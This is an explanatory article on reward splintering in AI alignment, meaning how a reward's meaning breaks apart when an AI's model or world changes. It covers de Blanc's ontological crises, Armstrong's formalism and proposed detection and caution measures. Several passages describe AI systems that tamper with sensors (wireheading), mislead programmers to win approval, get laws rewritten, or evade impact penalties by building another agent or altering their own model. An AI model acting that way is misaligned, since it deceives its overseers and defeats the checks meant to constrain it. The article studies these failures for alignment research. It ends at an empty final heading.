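# Reward splintering: how reward functions break apart in new environments

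## What reward splintering is and where the idea came from

Reward splintering is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably in accordance with human values. People give an AI system a goal that is clear in the setting where they defined it, but in a new setting the goal can mean several things, each calling for different actions. Stuart Armstrong named the problem when he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

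*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change in the meaning of "death", which before the twentieth century meant that the heart had stopped. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the start of brain decay occurred together. A stopped heart was the easiest to check, so it could serve as a sign of the others. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors now define death by the state of the brain and use "clinical death" for the older meaning. They will have to change the definition again if they ever learn to reconstruct brains.

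Suppose that engineers build an AI to prevent deaths and train it only on records from before heart surgery. The goals "keep hearts beating", "keep brains alive" and "keep people from becoming permanently unresponsive" all fit those records, and at that time it hardly mattered which one the AI had learned. In a modern hospital, an AI that keeps hearts beating would obstruct transplants, while one that keeps brains alive would encourage them. The last two goals also differ for a patient in an irreversible coma, whose brain is alive but who will never respond again. The engineers can't use the old records to choose between these goals, because the records contain no cases where the goals differ.

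A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. In the hospital, it might subtract one point for every death. A *feature* is a property of the world, such as "heart beating". A *model*, in Armstrong's sense, combines a set of features with the environments where they apply and the probabilities that connect them, so that someone who knows some of the features can predict others. *Out-of-distribution* describes situations unlike those in the training data. Franklin and colleagues imagine a program that learns to sort pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is the background color, and the program may learn only that. A wolf on grass is then out-of-distribution, and the program will probably classify it as a fox. People can often catch this mistake because they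 have a wider range of wolves in mind than the training pictures contained.

In the case of death, the world changed. A reward can also splinter because the AI gains a new ability. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose reward depends on the carbon dioxide that a network of sensors measures. Low readings and clean air go together until the AI finds a way to falsify the readings. The remaining possibility is that only the AI's model of the world changes, and the idea of reward splintering began with this case.

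### Ontological crises

In this literature, an agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model takes the world to contain. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that replaces its ontology with a better one. Its programmers have written its goal as a utility function, which scores states of the world much as a reward function does. They could only write that function over an ontology they understood, usually one they had designed. A powerful agent will eventually replace that ontology. Its goal may then refer to things that the new ontology does not contain, and the agent cannot plan until a person or procedure translates the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

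His example is an agent taught classical physics, with the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all.

One way around the problem is to define the goal entirely over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the agent may try to manipulate.

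He proposed instead to translate the goal from the old ontology, $O_0$, to the new one, $O_1$. The utility function $U$ scores only the states of $O_0$. If a function $\phi$ matches each state of $O_1$ to a state of $O_0$, or to a probability distribution over several, the agent can use $U$ to score a new state through its old counterpart. The translated goal is $U \circ \phi$.

That leaves the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states, and he wanted two nearly identical models to yield a nearly perfect match. He worked with small models in which each action $x$ has a table $T^x$ of probabilities for moving between hidden states, and a further table $A$ links each state to what the agent senses there. He also introduced a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be a true inverse. A good pair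 of maps should let either model simulate the other: translate a state across, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and the answer should be close to the direct prediction. The search therefore minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. His prose implies the form given here.)

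He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect.

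The example is easy because the agent can recognise the right end by sight. Suppose instead that the goal had been the third cell from the left. In a corridor of four, that is also the second cell from the right, but in a corridor of five, they are different cells. De Blanc's map would give the second cell from the right a utility of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5, so the agent would walk to the second from the right. The programmer may have wanted that, but the original goal had two equally good readings, and the method picks one without indicating that there was a choice.

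De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors change, or when the models are continuous. He also raised a more general version of the problem, in which the agent has a single model, the programmers have given utilities to only some of its states, and the agent has to generalise to the rest. He thought researchers should find out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

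### Labels as bundles

Armstrong took up questions of this kind in an August 2020 post on "model splintering", his term for what happens when a move to a new model leaves old concepts without a clear application. Ontological crises became a special case. In the slides for his talk *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong describes them as what happens "when models of physics splinter", and lists the move from Aristotle to Newton to quantum theory alongside changes in morality, such as those between honour, guilt and law as its foundation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, he described a continuum from questions with an obvious answer, such as whether a car in a new colour is still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is really not clear what to do.

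Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) explains these cases by arguing that most descriptive labels name a collection of correlated features, not anything fundamental. His main example is happiness, which goes with a sense of well-being, smiling, saying "I am happy" in a survey, and certain chemicals in the brain. It also goes with features so common that nobody lists them, such as being biological and having a continuous experience and identity. As long as these features occur together, nobody needs to ask which of them is happiness.

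The parts don't always occur together, though. A person with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. A person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, lacks some of the usual continuity. A simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Armstrong is inclined to include the person with amnesia and exclude the program, but he calls these judgements. Someone could extend the word to cover the program, or coin a new term for it.

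Franklin and colleagues go further and hold that every human concept is a bundle of this kind, except those that people can formalise in mathematics. That exception looks too broad, because a mathematically precise concept can still break if the theory it belongs to does not last. Mass has a precise mathematical role in Newton's physics, yet it is one of Armstrong's own examples of a concept that broke when physicists found that the speed of light is the same for every observer.

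When a concept breaks down, there isn't always a dispute about how to extend it. Armstrong told AXRP that relativity left little choice about how to carry energy and mass forward. Temperature, by contrast, has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. He suspected that examples from physics may be misleading, since its concepts tend to have a single clear successor. There is less reason to expect that of happiness or honour.

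### Why study the step between models

Much of the theory of AI starts with an ideal reasoner and then develops practical approximations to it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run it. In 2020, Armstrong complained that researchers study how closely a working model approximates the ideal, and how the ideal responds to evidence, but seldom study the transition from one imperfect working model to the next.

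When AIXI receives evidence for quantum mechanics, it moves weight from programs that reproduce classical physics to programs that reproduce quantum physics. It handles this transition well, but it shifts weight between programs after every observation, and nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as unusual. A designer who wanted to know when to re-examine the goal would get no warning. AIXI avoids de Blanc's crisis only because its reward arrives as a sensory input and never referred to atoms, an arrangement de Blanc had rejected.

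Armstrong grants that a defender of the ideal can always say in retrospect that a rich enough set of hypotheses would have included the quantum world from the start, and that the programmers could have defined the goal over all of them. But at the time, programmers can't include a feature that nobody has thought of. The same problem applies to de Blanc's suggestion that programmers specify a family of ontologies in advance and have the goal translated to all of them before switching the agent on, because the family has to contain the right ontology.

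For values, a further reason is that there is no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover the correct moral system and their opponents hope to construct one, but neither side has anything that a programmer could implement. People do have a partial set of moral rules and some sense of what would count as a good extension of them. Armstrong's favourite example, which he gave on AXRP, is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase did not intend that result, but one can follow the steps that led to it. He added that such extensions can also fail. The example shows that people sometimes extend their values well, but not whether a long series of individually reasonable steps will end anywhere that people would endorse.

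The approach also requires solving fewer problems in advance. A factory robot that sorts objects doesn't need a complete theory of its categories if workers remove most of the odd items first; it needs a way to handle those that get through. People don't have to settle the ethics of a willing slave race unless someone creates one. Paying attention to transitions also helps distinguish two kinds of failure. If a robot flips a Lego block over when the task was to put it on top of another, people can see the error and correct it with more feedback. But if people don't know whether a being without continuous identity could be happy, more feedback won't provide the answer.

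### Describing and rewarding

People redraw categories all the time, mostly without harm. Armstrong notes that nationality is far more useful than eye colour to a historian, while the reverse is true for a geneticist. He supposes there are probably equations for how an AI should divide up its descriptive labels, given the situations it is likely to meet and the computation required. If the AI chooses poorly, its predictions get worse, and it can choose again.

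Redefining a label has further consequences when a reward depends on it. If an AI has the task of increasing happiness, and its designers decide that people with anterograde amnesia do not have "true happiness", then those people's happiness is no longer a target, and the AI may freely sacrifice it to other goals. Similarly, whoever decides which patients count as alive for the AI that prevents deaths also decides which patients it will protect. Predictive accuracy cannot settle such choices, because two definitions may describe the facts equally well and still differ on whom the AI should help.

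Armstrong's slides give the human example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could be strongly loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without needing to rank them. Within a few years, Croatia had left Yugoslavia and communist rule had ended, so these loyalties conflicted. How strongly the person had held each one would not determine which should take priority.

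### How the term developed

The 2020 post already defined reward function splintering. Roughly, a reward function splinters when there are several natural ways to extend it to a new model and they disagree. A companion post, Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), supplied the mathematics, though a later post has mostly superseded it. The 2020 post is now the first entry in Armstrong's sequence *Generalised models*, followed by four more formal entries.

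*Reward splintering for AI design* followed on 21 July 2021 and turned to what an AI should do when its reward splinters. Another short post, *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability*, contrasted the idea with interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. Interpretability researchers start with an algorithm's complicated behaviour and look for a simple account of it, whereas people working on reward splintering start with a simple account of what the algorithm should do and want its complicated behaviour to stay faithful to that account.

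By March 2022, Armstrong was writing with Rebecca Gorman, and they distinguished two terms they had been using loosely. Model splintering meant the breakdown of features and concepts in general. Value splintering, or reward splintering, meant the case where that breakdown makes a value, goal or reward function invalid. They called the remedies concept extrapolation and value extrapolation. By the time Armstrong spoke to AXRP that September, he had moved from Oxford's institute to Aligned AI, a company working on those remedies.

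## How a reward function comes to have several meanings

Armstrong writes a model as $M = \{F, E, Q\}$, where $F$ is its set of features, $E$ is the set of environments where it holds, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over those environments. The model gives predictions of the form $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$, the probability that the world is in one group of environments given that it is in another. In a model of an ideal gas, $F$ contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. $Q$ expresses the ideal gas law, so any three of these quantities determine the fourth, and $E$ leaves out the extreme conditions where the law fails. Armstrong kept the definition loose so that it would also cover Newtonian mechanics, causal graphs and AIXI's programs. A feature can have several values at once, like the frequency of white light, or no value, like the height of white light.

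### Refinement and refactoring

Suppose a physicist adds a feature to the gas model for the volume that one mole of the gas's molecules takes up. The new model, $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$, can express the van der Waals equation, which treats nitrogen and oxygen differently. The old model had a single environment for "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure", and the new model has one for each kind of gas. A function $q$ maps each new environment to an old one by dropping the extra feature, so the litre of nitrogen and the litre of oxygen both map to the same environment in the old model.

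In general, $q$ applies only to a part of $E^*$, which Armstrong writes $E^*_0$. It has to reach every environment in $E$, so that the new model covers everything the old one did. The rest of $E^*$ consists of situations that the old model did not cover. To compare the two models' predictions, Armstrong translates the new ones into the old terms:

$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)),$$

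where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of all new environments that correspond to $E_1$. $M^*$ is a *refinement* of $M$ if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$ by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A refinement doesn't need new features. Moving from a training environment to a wider test environment with the same features also counts.

Now let $R$ be a reward function on the old model. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ on the new model such that

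$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0.$$

The new reward must match the old one wherever the old model applied. The equation doesn't constrain the new reward on the rest of $E^*$, so two refactorings can disagree there.

### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong's worked example comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark, and rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't. The old model records only colour and surface, and the reward is one point for each red object. A refined model adds shape and glow.

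Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen kinds of object, but only two of them ever turn up. Counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects therefore always gives the same total. So does any weighted sum of the four counts if the weights add up to one, and some of the weights can be negative. Armstrong gives this example of a reward that the AI might learn:

$$R' = \text{cube} + 0.5\,\text{smooth} + 0.5\,\text{dark} - \text{red}.$$

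An ordinary rube scores $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 1$ and an ordinary blegg scores 0, exactly as they do when the AI counts red objects. Nobody who watched the AI sort ordinary objects could tell that its reward penalised red. Unusual objects reveal the difference:

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
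| Blegg, but red | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rube, but blue | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, dark, furred egg | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Armstrong's slides show the last object with a question mark beside it. An AI that counts red objects would collect red bleggs, but one with reward $R'$ would try to get rid of them and would prefer a blue cube to a real rube.

The wrong sign on "red" does no harm as long as the old correlations hold, even if the AI sometimes sees only an object's colour. From $Q$, it can infer that a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube. If 99 in 100 red objects are rubes and the other is a red blegg, the expected score under $R'$ is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$, so the AI still treats the object as a rube. If fewer than half of red objects are rubes, the expected score is negative.

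The example also shows why new features need not splinter a reward. The refined model can describe a blue cube but gives it a probability of zero, and all the refactorings agree on everything that can occur. Armstrong then makes some rubes reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple. There are now four colours, but "red or reddish-purple" still picks out exactly the rubes, so the reward carries over intact. The reward splinters only when the AI has to deal with objects that combine the features in new ways.

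### Which extensions count as natural

If any disagreement between refactorings counted as splintering, every reward would splinter all the time. Armstrong imagines a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and a single rube with fur. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects give totals that differ by one, which hardly matters. Even adding an ordinary rube would create a disagreement, because "count red objects, except that one" matches the old reward on all the old objects and so is also a refactoring. Philosophers know this problem from the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. All the emeralds examined so far fit "grue" as well as they fit "green".

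Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*. A refactoring is natural if it meets three conditions:

1. $R^* \approx R \circ q$ on $E^*_0$, so it approximately matches the old reward wherever the old model applied.
2. $R^*$ can be simply defined from the new features and the old reward.
3. The new features are themselves simply defined.

The refinement *splinters* $R$ if there are two natural refactorings, $R^*$ and $R^{*\prime}$, that are not approximately equal on the new environments.

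Armstrong admits that these definitions contain two "weaselly terms", "simply" and "approximately equal". What counts as simple depends on the features available. In his example, a reward for heat is simple to state if the model gains the feature "temperature", while a reward for ordinary conditions is simple to state if it might instead gain "divergence from standard temperatures". "Approximately equal" requires someone to decide how much error to tolerate. He would probably replace the yes-or-no definition with degrees of naturalness and of splintering.

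A tolerance that suits the world now may be too loose once an AI has acted on the world. One red blegg among a billion rubes is negligible, but an AI that is rewarded for each red object and can paint bleggs will paint as many as it can. Franklin and colleagues connect splintering with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Someone who selects for a proxy selects for both the true goal and the difference between the proxy and that goal. So a rare disagreement between two refactorings deserves attention if the AI can make it common.

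Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on the requirement of simplicity when they spoke on AXRP. Filan noted that the Bitcoin blockchain gets longer almost every day, so an AI could keep considering new versions of each concept that flip at the latest length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly in this sense and that the space of possible extensions keeps growing, but he thought that the useful and acceptable ones do not multiply as the others do. Filan then imagined someone who wants a high bank balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong answered that such a preference should show in the person's behaviour, and that without such evidence an AI should ignore the flip, as scientists ignore "grue".

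Sometimes an exception that seems arbitrary is correct, though. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post described a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting AI should leave these two alone, because the manager wants it to sort "all the rubes except that one". Armstrong's reply to Filan would cover this case only if the AI has a feature such as "on display" and some evidence that the feature matters. If the AI's model lacks that feature, the exception looks as arbitrary to it as "grue".

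### Why the training environment remains the reference point

When an AI refines its model many times, checking for splintering at each step may not be enough. Strict refactoring carries over from step to step. If $q'$ maps a third model back to the second, then $R^{**}(e^{**}) = R^*(q'(e^{**})) = R(q(q'(e^{**})))$ wherever both maps apply, so $R^{**}$ is also a refactoring of the original reward. But Armstrong shows that natural refactoring does not always carry over in this way.

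In his example, all the red objects in training are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, while in the wider world colour and shape are independent. The AI starts with a model that contains only colour, and its reward is to count red objects. When it moves to the wider world with the same model, "count red" is the only natural extension of its reward, because the model has no other feature to count. By the time the AI learns to recognise shapes, its reward is already "count red" in a world full of red eggs and blue cubes, so there is again only one natural extension. The reward therefore doesn't splinter at either step.

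But if the AI compares its final model directly with the training environment, it finds that the people who labelled the objects could have been rewarding red objects or cubes. If each colour and each shape is equally common, these two rewards disagree about half of all objects. The AI missed this ambiguity during training because it settled on "red" before it could recognise a cube. Both extensions are natural by Armstrong's own definition, so only the uniqueness of the natural extension fails to carry over. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering directly from a model of the training environment.

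### A reward that splinters in stages

*Reward splintering for AI design* follows one reward through a series of changes. An AI talks to people one at a time, and after each conversation the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". Let $f_h$ be 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. In the training data, the reward $R$ equals $f_h$.

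The AI first adds a feature $f_m$ for whether the person was in a good mood beforehand. This improves its predictions, since cheerful people presumably click "happy" more often. It gives the AI no reason to doubt that the reward depends on the click, so the reward function extends easily to the new set of features.

Next, the AI adds a feature $f_s$ for whether the person smiled, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly in the training data. The reward might depend on the click, the smile or some mixture of the two. Armstrong says the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward has not, because in all the AI's data, whatever produces more smiles also produces more happy clicks.

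The reward itself splinters when the AI meets people who smile and leave without filling in the survey, and bored people who click at random. Suppose that, out of 100 people, a closing joke gets 90 smiles and 40 happy clicks, while a reminder about the survey gets 50 smiles and 80 happy clicks. An AI that maximises smiles will tell the joke and one that maximises clicks will give the reminder, but the training data do not determine which it should do.

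Another kind of splintering can occur even when it is clear which features matter. Armstrong gives the AI two jobs, as a police officer and a social worker, and adds a feature $f_l$ for whether it enforced the law when it needed to. In training, each situation had either a survey or a law to enforce, never both, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then the AI fines a driver, who clicks "disappointed" on the survey. The AI gets 1 if the reward is the sum of the two features, and 0 if it is the smaller of the two. Both rules fit the training data if undefined features are left out, so the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

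Learning more can also let an AI combine rewards that had split. The AI might develop a feature $f_a$ for human approval and notice that its programmers approve of both happy clicks and law enforcement. It could then infer a more general reward, "do what the programmers approve of", which also covers the disappointed driver. This would settle the conflict only if approval is a clearer concept than the two it replaces. An AI can also influence approval, for instance by misleading its programmers, so the broader reward may splinter again.

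In the earlier stages, the correlations break because the AI learns more or meets new people, but in the last stage the AI breaks one itself. Armstrong divides "enforce the law" into what the law says, $f_L$, and whether anyone enforces it, $f_e$. During training, the AI has no influence over what the law says. A sufficiently powerful AI could have the law rewritten so that it is easy to enforce, and then enforce it perfectly. Armstrong suggests that an AI should be especially cautious about this kind of splintering.

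### Wireheading and low impact

Wireheading fits the same pattern. An AI wireheads when it gets a high reward by manipulating the channel that measures its success instead of achieving what people wanted. In the blegg and rube example, Armstrong supposes that the AI's model has ten features: an object's actual colour, shape, surface, glow and metal content, and the AI's detector readings for each. The readings were always correct in training, so "sort real rubes" and "make the detectors report rubes" described the reward equally well. Once the AI can interfere with the detectors, it can do the second without doing the first. Franklin and colleagues point out that the measuring system is usually much smaller than what it measures. Taking over a network of carbon dioxide sensors, for example, may be far easier than cleaning the atmosphere.

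More training data of the same kind won't remove the wireheading interpretation. Armstrong told AXRP that this interpretation is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits them perfectly. An AI trained on videos of happy people can satisfy its reward by filling the universe with such videos. But Armstrong also said he strongly believed, though he had not proven, that the next most plausible interpretation would be close to what people want. An AI with a good model of the world would know that the videos show actual people who are sometimes happy, and "make people happy" fits the data far more easily than something about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, ruling out wireheading would solve much of the problem.

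Thinking of wireheading as splintering is useful in practice because an AI whose model includes situations where the detectors are wrong can notice that its reward is ambiguous before it tampers with one. But if the AI has already settled on the readings as its reward when it discovers by accident that it can change them, it has no reason to treat the discovery as a problem.

The same difficulty can arise with a safety measure that researchers add to a reward. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. It is meant to keep the AI from gaining power or causing large side effects. Armstrong and Gorman accept that the measure tracks power and side effects in typical situations, but argue that it stops doing so in more general ones. For instance, an AI might build a second,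 powerful agent while its own measured abilities stay the same. The formula is still well defined, but it no longer limits power and side effects as its designers intended.

*Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an AI must calculate its impact using its own imperfect model of the world. When the AI refines that model, the concept of low impact may splinter, and the new version should still reflect what people care about. The AI also has an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. The review describes this incentive as even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the altered model would free the AI to pursue its goals in the real world.

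### Unfamiliar data and changing models

Armstrong presented splintering as a way to describe out-of-distribution problems in general. Koen Holtman, whose *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) models related failures, thought the link was weak. In a comment on the 2020 post, he described a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to go by colour. Showing it a white cat takes it out-of-distribution but doesn't change its features or probabilities. Holtman suggested that going out-of-distribution happens to a system, whereas model splintering is something a learning system does to itself. He added that many learning systems, including AIXI and most deep neural networks, never change their set of features.

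Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case may apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can reduce the risk from unfamiliar data by improving the system's environment or helping the system notice when conditions are unfamiliar. They would address harmful changes to its features by adding safeguards to the learning system itself. He agreed that once something has gone wrong, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the AI could do for itself without being switched off.

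Armstrong's definitions give him a good answer, because they already count a larger set of environments with the same features as a refinement. But in Holtman's example, only an observer's model becomes larger. The classifier doesn't represent the change, so it can't check whether its reward has splintered. For an AI to handle these situations itself, as Armstrong hopes, it must therefore represent its own training environment and be able to compare it with later ones.

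Holtman also proposed a way to avoid splintering. Designers would define the reward only in terms of readings from the AI's physical sensors and commands to its physical actuators, and ensure every refinement keeps those features. The AI could then revise the rest of its model without making the reward ambiguous. This resembles the sensory goal that de Blanc rejected, and it shares the weakness that an AI can falsify the readings.

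A system may have to learn even the link between a fixed feature and the hardware it stands for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. In that model, the actions the agent compares should control the actuators. But the model might also include a copy of the agent's own computer, and the copy's output might control the actuators instead. The agent would then be comparing actions that have no effect in its model. The paper argues that a preference for compact models will usually prevent this, given a long record of observations and some random exploration. Holtman also relies on simplicity to exclude unwanted interpretations, but he applies it to predictions. An agent can test predictions against experience, but it can't test in the same way whether people meant "count red" or "count cubes".

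A reader of a later post by Armstrong and Gorman asked how splintering differs from *underspecification*, the machine learning term for a training process that can produce many different predictors with similar accuracy. The two differ little for Holtman's classifier, since "black" and "cat-shaped" fit the training pictures equally well. But Armstrong's formalism also helps when the model itself changes, because we can use the map $q$ to ask whether an old reward still has a clear meaning among features that did not exist when people defined it.

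Armstrong wrote in 2020 that he could connect almost every recent AI safety post he had read to his idea, and warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". Two years later, he told AXRP that he was not sure the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. He had built it partly to assure himself that any change of ontology, however strange, could be expressed in a common language. The language was so general that he could easily construct toy examples where a concept extends safely and others where it cannot. He thought only experiments would show which kind human values resemble.

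## How an AI could detect splintering and what it should do then

Armstrong's definition of splintering requires someone to judge which extensions of a reward are simple and how much disagreement between them matters. In 2021, he proposed a measure that an AI could calculate for itself. The AI has training data that people have labelled with a reward $R$, and a collection of candidate rewards $r$ that might extend it. It gives each candidate the weight

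$$f(r) = \exp(-d(r,R) - c(r)),$$

where $d(r,R)$ is the distance between $r$ and $R$ on the training data and $c(r)$ is the complexity of $r$. Simple candidates that fit the data well get the most weight. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected score that the AI could reach under $r$ if it pursued nothing else. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) - m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

In the first term, the AI uses the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each candidate, but in the second it must use one policy for the weighted mixture of all the candidates. No policy can do better on a candidate than that candidate's best policy, so the measure is never negative. It is zero when a single policy is best for every candidate.

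Take the survey AI, whose reward might depend on happy clicks or on smiles, and give each candidate a weight of 0.5 for simplicity. The AI can choose between policies A, B and C:

| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C, in a harder case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best score is 1 for both clicks and smiles, so the first term is 1. C has the best average, 0.8, so the measure is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. In the harder case, A and B tie for the best average at 0.55, and the measure rises to 0.45.

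If the weights are probabilities, this is what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information, the average amount the AI would gain by learning which reward is right before it acts. In the harder case, the answer is worth 0.45, so the AI should be willing to give up more to get it.

The measure stays low when a disagreement doesn't affect what the AI should do, as with the single furred rube among a billion. But it rises if the AI has to choose between painting bleggs red and making new cubes, even before it has painted anything. Armstrong suggests that the AI should conclude its reward has splintered once the measure passes some threshold. He does not say how to set the threshold. It would have to depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the measure.

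Koen Holtman asked Armstrong how far he trusted such methods. Holtman wrote that machine learning researchers already have many measures of uncertainty, which prevent many failures, but that anyone who expects them to catch every unknown danger will be disappointed. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he wants to automate the whole process of getting through these situations, including detection.

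That reply doesn't answer the objection. The AI can compare only the candidates it has, on only the outcomes its model contains. If every candidate is some version of "get happy clicks", the measure may be zero while the AI does something that nobody wants. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong concedes a similar point, that if an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will make it protect human happiness. He told AXRP that finding the right candidate is harder than choosing it. If an AI is deciding between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the work is done. Most machine learning systems produce only one candidate, so his company worked first on producing several.

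### Acting cautiously

When the candidate rewards conflict, an AI can look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. In the harder case above, an AI that maximises the average score chooses A or B and risks scoring 0.1, while one that maximises the minimum score chooses C and gets 0.5 whichever reward is right.

Armstrong suggests starting with a *smooth minimum*, which gives more weight to lower scores without ignoring the others. One version, for a policy that scores $u$ and $v$ under two rewards, is

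$$\frac{e^{-u}u + e^{-v}v}{e^{-u} + e^{-v}}.$$

A and B each get about 0.36 by this formula, and C gets 0.5. If C scored only 0.3 under each reward, the ordinary minimum would still rank it first, but the smooth minimum would rank A and B above it. Armstrong uses a formula of this kind, with adjustable weights, for someone who values both generosity and reading interesting books. Such a person would object to giving up reading forever, however much good the extra generosity did. But someone who wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction may be content to put all their effort where it does the most good.

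He favors starting with too much caution because human value is fragile, so losing one part of it may ruin the rest. As the AI learns more about people's preferences, it should learn about this fragility directly and replace the smooth minimum with something better suited to those preferences.

An AI could also use splintering to decide how cautious to be. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its possible actions instead of taking the single best one. Armstrong argues that the design gives no useful way to choose the size of that fraction. He thinks an AI should become more cautious the more its reward splinters.

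Armstrong compares this to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. The AI assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If the designer had only grass and gravel in mind, the reward gives little evidence about how to treat a new kind of terrain. The AI therefore works out which true rewards would explain the designer's choice, and plans cautiously where those rewards differ. In experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects and the exploitation of flawed rewards. Armstrong calls his own idea almost the same, but he starts with a known reward whose features have become uncertain, while inverse reward design starts with an unknown true reward.

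The choice of formula matters here too. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting 100 times the variance of each state's reward. Applied to whole policies, that variance penalty would make an AI prefer a policy that scores 0.5 under each of two possible rewards to one that scores 0.5 under the first and 1 under the second, even though the latter policy is at least as good under both.

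A minimum also ignores trade-offs, as Armstrong himself points out in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. An AI that maximises the minimum would choose scores of 0.11 and 0.11 over scores of 1 and 0.1, giving up 0.89 on one reward to gain 0.01 on the other. In some of his examples, there is no limit to how much such an AI would give up. He argues that designers with a good reason to expect a minimum to be safer can build that reason into a weighted average, which can also take account of other gains. But he accepts that people may be bad at building such averages, in which case a minimum might be safer in practice.

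A reader offered a counterexample in which a driver must cross a field where an opponent has laid a limited number of mines in the most harmful places, so the driver has to reason about the worst case. The example fits an AI that someone is trying to deceive, but it fits ordinary splintering less well because no opponent decides which extension of a reward is right. For ordinary splintering, Armstrong's two positions are compatible if the minimum is a temporary measure for an AI that doesn't yet know the trade-offs.

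### Staying close to the familiar

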